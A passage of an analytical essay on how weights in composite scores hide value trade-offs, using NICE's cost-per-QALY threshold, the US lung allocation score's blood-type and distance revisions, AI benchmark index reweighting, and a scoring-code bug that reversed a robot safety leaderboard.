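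That argument is right that an elected government has a better claim than a technical body to set the price of a year of health. But it doesn't justify removing the duty to consult, since the people affected may know about consequences that ministers have overlooked.

The main consequence is that money spent on a new drug can't pay for other care. Suppose the NHS could otherwise gain one QALY for every £20,000. A drug that adds 100 QALYs at £35,000 each costs £3.5 million, which would have produced 175 QALYs elsewhere. Unlike the patients who get the drug, most of those who lose the other care don't know they are affected.

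Public claims about the change tend to count only the first group. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports an estimate from the drug companies' trade body. NICE expects three to five more approvals a year, on top of about 70. *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal* (Bone, 2026) reports that the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office in September 2026 to examine whether the deal offers value for money. In their letter, they raised the need for a comprehensive impact assessment.

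NICE also treats similar patients differently under the new threshold, because it does not apply the threshold to past rejections. A medicine that it turned down in 2024 at £33,000 per QALY stays rejected unless the company has good reason to request a new appraisal, while an identical medicine could pass in 2026.

### The US lung allocation score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US rules for donated organs, began ranking lung patients by a 100-point composite score on 9 March 2023. It has since changed the score twice. The table shows the original weights and those in effect since May 2026:

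| Criterion | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having once donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

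The network consulted widely on the original weights. UNOS's *Continuous distribution format provides a single, composite score for each match* describes an exercise based on the analytic hierarchy process, in which patients, donors' families and anyone else interested could compare the criteria. The lung committee used the results and then invited public comment in August and September 2021.

Some people wanted urgency to count twice as much as survival after a transplant. According to the minutes in OPTN (2021), the chair thought the data supported equal weights. But data can't establish how much an early death matters compared with a longer life after surgery. The committee did discuss the ratio openly, which most builders of scores don't do.

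The harm came from a different part of the score. Patients with blood type O can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs suit patients of every blood type. The committee gave blood type a weight of 5 to compensate patients who are hard to match. If s is the share of donors who are incompatible with a patient, the patient received

5 × (100^s − 1) ÷ 99

points. For type O, s is about 0.5, which gives only 0.455 points. The full 5 points would have required a blood type that no donor matched. The criterion therefore had a listed weight of 5, but it could never separate two patients by even half a point.

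The committee had considered giving type O patients more points, but a simulation predicted that they would do well without them. The simulation was wrong because it let type O patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Swanner (2023) reports in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* that transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276 in the first three months. Their share of all transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent, although they made up about half of the waiting list.

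The monitoring report with these figures came out in July 2023. After a two-week comment period, the board approved a correction on 22 September, which took effect five days later. The correction left the weight at 5 and changed the scale, so that type O patients receive all 5 points, type B patients 2.24 and type A patients 0.30.

The network publishes its formulas, so anyone can convert these points into days of life. Suppose two adults, one with type O blood and one with type A, are waiting for the same type O lungs and otherwise differ only in urgency. The type O patient can expect to live for 300 of the next 365 days without a transplant. Under the original scale, the type A patient ranked higher if they could expect to live for fewer than 277 days. After the correction, they ranked higher only if they could expect fewer than 157.

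Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, found that the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29 per cent but stayed well below the rate for type A. They also estimated that if the corrected scale had applied from the start, type O patients would have had about 58 more transplants and 4.6 fewer deaths, while type A patients would have had about 49 fewer transplants and 4.1 more deaths. Total deaths would have stayed at about 105. If this exploratory estimate is right, the correction made access fairer without saving lives overall. That is a defensible choice, but it is a value judgment for the committee, and correcting the simulation did not settle it.

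### A larger change than the weights suggest

The second revision was more contentious. Lungs travelled further under the composite score. HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* gives a median distance of 193 nautical miles before the score and 417 after the blood-type correction. Lungs also increasingly went to patients out of the official order. In November 2025, the board raised the weight on closeness from 10 to 15 as an emergency measure, hoping that simpler logistics would lead people to follow the ranking.

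The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, objects in *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* that the board acted without prior public comment and against the unanimous opposition of its own lung committee. The board reduced all the other weights in proportion, which kept the ratios between them the same, so it didn't have to reopen the balance between, say, children and urgent adults.

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) also sets out a new scale for distance, which matters more than the new weight. A patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored 1.25 points less than one at 400 miles under the old formulas, and scores 9 points less under the new one. That penalty is about seven times as large, although the weight rose only by half.

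Suppose a patient 400 miles away can expect to live for 300 of the next 365 days without a transplant. A patient 1,000 miles away, alike in other respects, used to rank higher if they could expect fewer than 241 days. Since the weight on closeness rose from 10% to 15%, they rank higher only if they can expect fewer than 94. The board had a serious reason to make the change, since a fair ranking does little good if people don't follow it. But someone who read only the percentages would badly underestimate what distant patients lost.

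### When AI indexes change their weights

Artificial Analysis revised its Decision Index on 8 November 2026. The index compares models that choose between answers and report how confident they are. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed WildGuardTest, a test of how well models recognise harmful content, because of its "high saturation", meaning most models already did very well on it. The other three tests in the first version each had 25 per cent of the weight, so WildGuardTest must have had the remaining 25 per cent.

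The statistical reason is sound because such a test barely affects the current ranking. But a weight of zero also applies to future models. A developer could now raise a model's score by improving its results on other tests at the expense of its ability to recognise harmful content. The firm could have prevented this by still requiring models to pass the test to be ranked.

The new version also scores confidence as well as correctness. If p is the model's confidence in its answer, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the answer scores

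50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

A wrong answer given with complete confidence scores 0, while a wrong answer given with 50 per cent confidence scores 37.5. On a document-reading test, one model got 36 per cent of the documents entirely right and another got 24 per cent, but they tied because the second model's confidence was more realistic.

This makes sense for a company that sends uncertain cases to a person. But the score averages the benefit over every possible confidence threshold, and very few of those thresholds matter to a hospital that acts only on answers above 99 per cent confidence. The formula also treats all mistakes alike, whether the model misreads a receipt or wrongly rejects a job applicant.

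In the October rebuild of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis dropped three tests, added two and revised three. It gave knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each. Nobody can derive these weights from test results, because they depend on a view about which kinds of work matter.

Even removing easy questions changes how a composite score trades one skill against another. For one physics test, the firm took 70 questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. If the test's weight stays the same, each of the 40 remaining questions counts 1.75 times as much as before. This separates the best models more clearly, but it also lets an advantage in very hard physics offset more weakness in office work.

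### A bug fix that reversed a safety ranking

The code that calculates a score can change it more than any published weight does. VLA-Arena is a public leaderboard for AI models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It reports each model's task success rate and a safety cost, which rises when, for example, the robot touches an obstacle or an object falls. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) audited two versions of the code that calculates this cost.

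The older version of the code compared objects' positions with the wrong starting positions. When Jiang kept the robot still, the code recorded teapots as fallen in 87 per cent of trials and some other objects as fallen in every trial. It penalised falls only when the robot completed its task, so a model that succeeded more often received more false penalties.

The developers rewrote the code in July 2026 and labelled the change a "non-breaking" bug fix. Jiang scored the same recorded robot movements with both versions. These are the results for two models on one set of tasks, where a lower cost is supposed to mean safer behaviour:

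| | π0 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 89% | 36% |
| Average cost, older code | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Average cost, revised code | 1.1 | 15.3 |

The revised code ties the cost to failure instead of penalising success, as the older code did. It also penalises falls in failed attempts and each moment of contact with an obstacle. Under the revised code, the models have almost the same cost when they succeed, and nearly all of SmolVLA's extra cost comes from its failures.

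Part of this reflects real clumsiness, since an obstacle did move or tip over in most of the SmolVLA attempts that only the revised code penalised for contact. But a robot that fails harmlessly is different from one that fails by knocking things down, and Jiang doesn't regard either version's order as a validated safety ranking. Somebody still has to decide how much a failed attempt that causes no damage should count against a robot's safety.

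The older code is also still in circulation, even though it has been corrected. Of the leaderboard's 30 entries, 26 fit a numerical pattern that the older code produces. The standard installation package still contains it, as do 14 of 18 public copies of the project. Most people who install these copies have probably never decided how to penalize falls.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to publish exchange rates in plain units, such as days of life per hundred miles. On a curved scale the rate varies, so a builder would need to give rates for several typical cases. Publication also exposes officials to outrage, since many people object to trading lives against other goods. It isn't enough by itself, because NICE's threshold was public for decades before anyone changed it.

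Separate scores reveal some problems that a total hides. Jiang recommends reporting safety costs separately for successful and failed attempts, which would have shown that π0's penalties came from its successful ones. Separate scores suit a buyer with time to compare models, but they suit organ allocation less well, because someone has to offer the lungs to one patient first, and separate lists for urgency and distance don't determine which patient that should be.

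A leaderboard can also let its users set the weights, but they may adjust them until they get the answer they want. In the two-plan example, an officer who prefers Plan A can give deaths any weight below 58 per cent and then present the score as support. Developers could do the same in advertisements. Sha and Zhao found 23 models that came first under at least one set of random weights, so the developer of any of these models could publish a ranking with it on top.

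The objection is strong, but it applies to fixed weights too. A builder who has seen the results can tune the weights before publishing them, and nobody outside will know. Builders can guard against tuning by choosing the weights before seeing the options, for example by swing weighting, and keeping a record of later changes. Jiang took a similar precaution by registering predictions before collecting new data. Software could also show the result under the standard weights beside the result under the user's own. For lung allocation, though, user-set weights would be a mistake, since each hospital could favour its own patients.

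Giving each weight a named owner and a review date would keep it from going unrevised through neglect. The emergency change to the lung score, for example, lapses after 12 months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it following public comment. Reviews take time and attract lobbying, and an owner can change a weight for poor reasons. Ministers took the power to set the NICE threshold so that they could carry out an increase already announced alongside a trade deal. New weights also make editions harder to compare, which the owner can limit by publishing one edition under both the old and new weights.

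An incident can also trigger a review, as it did for type O patients, but only if somebody records results for each affected group. Small numbers can mislead. Chance could plausibly explain a fall from 308 transplants to 276, but could hardly explain the drop in type O patients' share from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent. The people monitoring a score should therefore decide in advance which figures would prompt a review.

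Reviewers then have to establish whether the weights caused the failure. After the Minab strike, a larger weight on civilian deaths would have been the wrong remedy if the planners didn't know the building was a school. The lung committee had to correct both a prediction and a trade-off, because its simulation had matched patients with lungs they could never receive and its scale had given type O patients less than a tenth of the points available for blood type.
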